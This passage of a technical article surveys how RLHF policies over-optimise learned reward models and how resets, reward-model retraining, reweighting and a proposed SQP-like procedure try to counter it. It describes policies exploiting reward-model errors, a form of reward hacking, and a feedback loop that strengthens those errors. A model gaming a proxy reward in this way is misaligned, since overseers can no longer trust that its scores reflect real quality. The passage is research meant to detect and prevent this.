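A weaker penalty doesn't explain the improvement from resets. The paper compares resets with a range of constant penalties and with a penalty that fell to $\beta/k$ in round $k$ while the reference stayed fixed. The falling penalty did better than a constant one, but not as well as resets. In another comparison, a run with resets and a run with a correspondingly weaker penalty reached similar proxy rewards after about 1,200 steps, as the theory predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. The two policies would have been identical at their shared optimum, so the difference must come from how training proceeded.

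*Gradient Regularization* attributes the benefit of resets to flatness. If training continues after the proxy reward levels off, the policy moves into a flatter region, where the reward model tends to be more accurate. The reset then keeps the policy near that region. Leaving more steps between resets generally gave better results, which is consistent with this explanation, but the evidence linking flatness to accuracy comes mainly from a single run.

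The benefit was less consistent on AlpacaFarm's general instructions. Resets beat an ordinary KL penalty by half a point with the smallest model, but lost to it by half a point with the middle one and by 3.6 points with the largest. Resets changed DPO's win rates on the summarisation task by less than two points in either direction.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the learned policy supplies both the responses and the reference for the next round. It proves that some settings make the policy oscillate indefinitely or lose its variety, while others keep it stable. The results concern IPO and DPO, so they don't directly cover a separate reward model, but they show that moving the reference can cause instability as well as drift.

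### Retraining on the current policy's responses

Retraining the reward model on new comparisons of the current policy's responses is the closest equivalent to rebuilding SQP's quadratic. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers of production systems rarely run the RLHF pipeline just once; they keep updating the preference data and reward models.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining the reward model over four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their main reward model had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced human judges. In each round, the policy answered 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions twice, and the gold model chose the better answer to each. They then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

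They varied three parts of the process:

| Choice | Options | Most reliable option |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The latest round's, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all of them pooled | All pooled |
| Reward | The latest reward model, a combination of all the models' scores, or a model with their averaged parameters | Little difference with the small reward model |
| Starting policy | The supervised policy, the last trained policy, or a blend of the last round's starting and trained policies | The supervised policy |

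In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, every way of combining the comparisons kept it positive at those distances, as long as each round started from the supervised policy. Pooling gave the highest scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats.

Much of that advantage probably came from having more data. By the fourth round, the pooled set had 4,000 comparisons, while the other two sets still had 1,000 each. The fixed-size sample, which mixed old and new comparisons, did only slightly better than the latest round's data alone. Gao and colleagues found a minimum of about 2,000 comparisons, so 1,000 may have been too few.

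SQP doesn't need to pool old and new data, because exact derivatives at the new point are enough to build the next quadratic model. But a reward model learns from noisy or limited samples, and old comparisons still contain useful information about what people prefer.

Combining reward models helped more when Wolf and colleagues increased the models' size to 160 million parameters. By the fourth round, averaging the models' scores or taking the lowest gave results close to those from pooled data.

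Gains faded after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four whichever options Wolf and colleagues chose. They also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards and found a mismatch that the average scores did not fully show. It grew again at large KL divergences in every round, fastest in the first.

Continuing from the last trained policy led to over-optimisation again in the second round, and the average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of the last round's starting and trained policies gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most didn't recover. An SQP method can leave a bad point as soon as it has a better model, but an over-optimised policy may have lost so much variety that it rarely produces the better responses that training would need to reinforce.

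Restarting from the supervised policy avoids this problem, but it repeats the earlier training each time and limits how far the policy can improve. Wolf and colleagues didn't test restarting from the last checkpoint that passed a check, which is the option closest to what SQP does.

Retraining also has no general convergence guarantee. A known theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the responses. PPO may not meet this condition, because a small change in the rewards can produce a very different policy.

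### Reweighting old comparisons

If new comparisons are too expensive, a trainer can give more weight to old ones that resemble the current policy's responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, weight a comparison between $y_1$ and $y_2$ by

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)},$$

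where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the supervised policy that produced the comparisons. In principle, this makes the old data stand in for comparisons of the current policy's own responses.

Reweighting matters most when the reward model is too simple to be accurate for all answers. Suppose an extra hundred words raises the true reward of short answers by 1 but lowers that of long answers by 0.2, and the reward model can learn only one value for length. If 80% of the comparisons involve short answers, it learns a value of about +0.76. Once the policy writes long answers, reweighting might give the long-answer comparisons 90% of the total weight. The learned value would then be about −0.08, which has the right sign for long answers but is still too close to zero.

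Reweighting the old comparisons cannot help if none of them resemble the current responses. Very uneven weights also make the reward model depend on a few comparisons, and the paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight.

In the language-model experiments, the policy trained on 100,000 samples before each retraining of the reward model, and the KL reference was reset to the current policy at each retraining. After three stages, the win rate was 3 to 28 percentage points higher than with PPO or GRPO alone, across six combinations of model and task. In one test with a 1-billion-parameter model, retraining increased the running time from 549 to 653 minutes.

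It isn't clear how much of this came from the weights. In a single-seed comparison, ordinary PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the reference without retraining the reward model raised it to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so moving the reference alone gave about two thirds of the gain.

To keep the weights stable, Ackermann and colleagues also raised them to the power of 0.001. A pair that has become a million times more likely then counts only 1.4% more than one whose probability hasn't changed. Powers up to 0.03 gave win rates between 70% and 74%, with no clear trend. None of the ablations retrained the reward model with equal weights, so some of the benefit may have come from training a new model whose random errors the policy hadn't yet learned to exploit.

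The better evidence for reweighting itself comes from a two-dimensional example with a very small reward model and unflattened weights. With reweighting, the policy came close to the best possible reward in three stages, while ordinary PPO stalled.

### When retraining reinforces the error

Retraining on new data doesn't always correct a reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a feedback loop in which the policy exploits an error, the policy's responses become the next training set, and retraining strengthens the error. In their simulation, the reward model learned from accurate ratings but kept only the 50 most recent samples. The policy first moved towards the best answer, then drifted away from it. The drift was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and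 a larger model often helped.

One remedy discounts a response's score if training the reward model on that response would lower it, because the score is then probably too high. One version estimates this effect from the reward model's last update, without consulting the judge about each candidate. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter policy, it won 54.6% of decided comparisons against ordinary iterated training. A version that did consult the judge won 63.2%, so the estimate captured only part of the benefit.

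Retraining can also be slow to remove a bias already present in the preference data. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), each round added rankings of responses to 2,560 new prompts, pooled them with the old data and restarted from the initial policy. The bias grew about as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first, and more slowly in the fourth. Retraining largely suppressed it only in the fifth round, and this lowered response quality somewhat. Before using the new reward model for a long run, a trainer should therefore check that retraining has changed the scores that caused the failure.

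### A combined procedure

A procedure modelled on SQP could combine these responses as follows:

1. Train from the last accepted checkpoint until the policy reaches a set KL divergence from it, then save the result as a candidate.
2. Have people compare the candidate's responses with the checkpoint's on new prompts, and calculate the actual-to-predicted ratio.
3. Accept the candidate if the ratio is at least 0.25. Otherwise, go back to the checkpoint.
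4. In either case, pool the new comparisons with the old ones, collect more from the current policy, and retrain the reward model. After a rejection, include more of the candidate's responses, and check that the new reward model no longer favours them.
5. Move the reference to the accepted checkpoint only after retraining. Keep a separate limit on the total distance from the supervised policy, in case the checks miss a shared error.
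6. If a candidate fails again straight after retraining, halve the KL limit. Stop when the predicted gain is too small to measure with the available comparisons.

Here are three rounds with invented numbers, a KL limit of 1 nat and 1,000 comparisons per check:

| Round | Predicted gain | Candidate's wins | Measured gain | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 600 | 0.41 | 0.68 | Accept and retrain |
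| 2 | 0.50 | 490 | −0.04 | −0.08 | Roll back and retrain |
| 3 | 0.30 | 560 | 0.24 | 0.80 | Accept and retrain |

The candidate's 490 wins in the second round are within sampling error of a tie, so it isn't necessarily worse. But the reward model predicted about 622 wins, and chance is very unlikely to explain that gap. The trainer returns to the first round's checkpoint and retrains the reward model with the failed candidate's responses in the pool. The trainer keeps the KL limit at 1 nat because the failed check doesn't show whether the step was too long or the reward model's direction was wrong.

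The third round starts from the same checkpoint and takes a step of the same size, but the new reward model leads the policy in a different direction. It predicts a smaller gain, and most of that gain is real. A ratio of 0.80 would normally allow a larger trust region, but its standard error is about 0.2, so the trainer leaves the limit unchanged. After the two accepted steps, the policy is roughly 2 to 4 nats from its starting point, depending on how far the directions of the steps agree.

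Researchers have tested several of these steps separately. KL limits are standard, and people training models often return to the best saved checkpoint. Wolf and colleagues tested retraining on pooled comparisons, and Ackermann and colleagues tested moving the reference when the reward model is retrained, though without new comparisons. The ratio test has worked on simulated robot tasks, where the simulator supplies the true reward. No published experiment seems to have tested the whole procedure on a language model.

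The first step is the least certain, because Wolf and colleagues got poor results when they continued from the last trained policy. They continued whether or not the previous round had helped, while this procedure continues only from checkpoints that passed a check. But a checkpoint can pass even if its outputs have lost much of their variety. A cautious trainer could restart from the supervised policy after each retraining, though this would mean repeating the earlier training.
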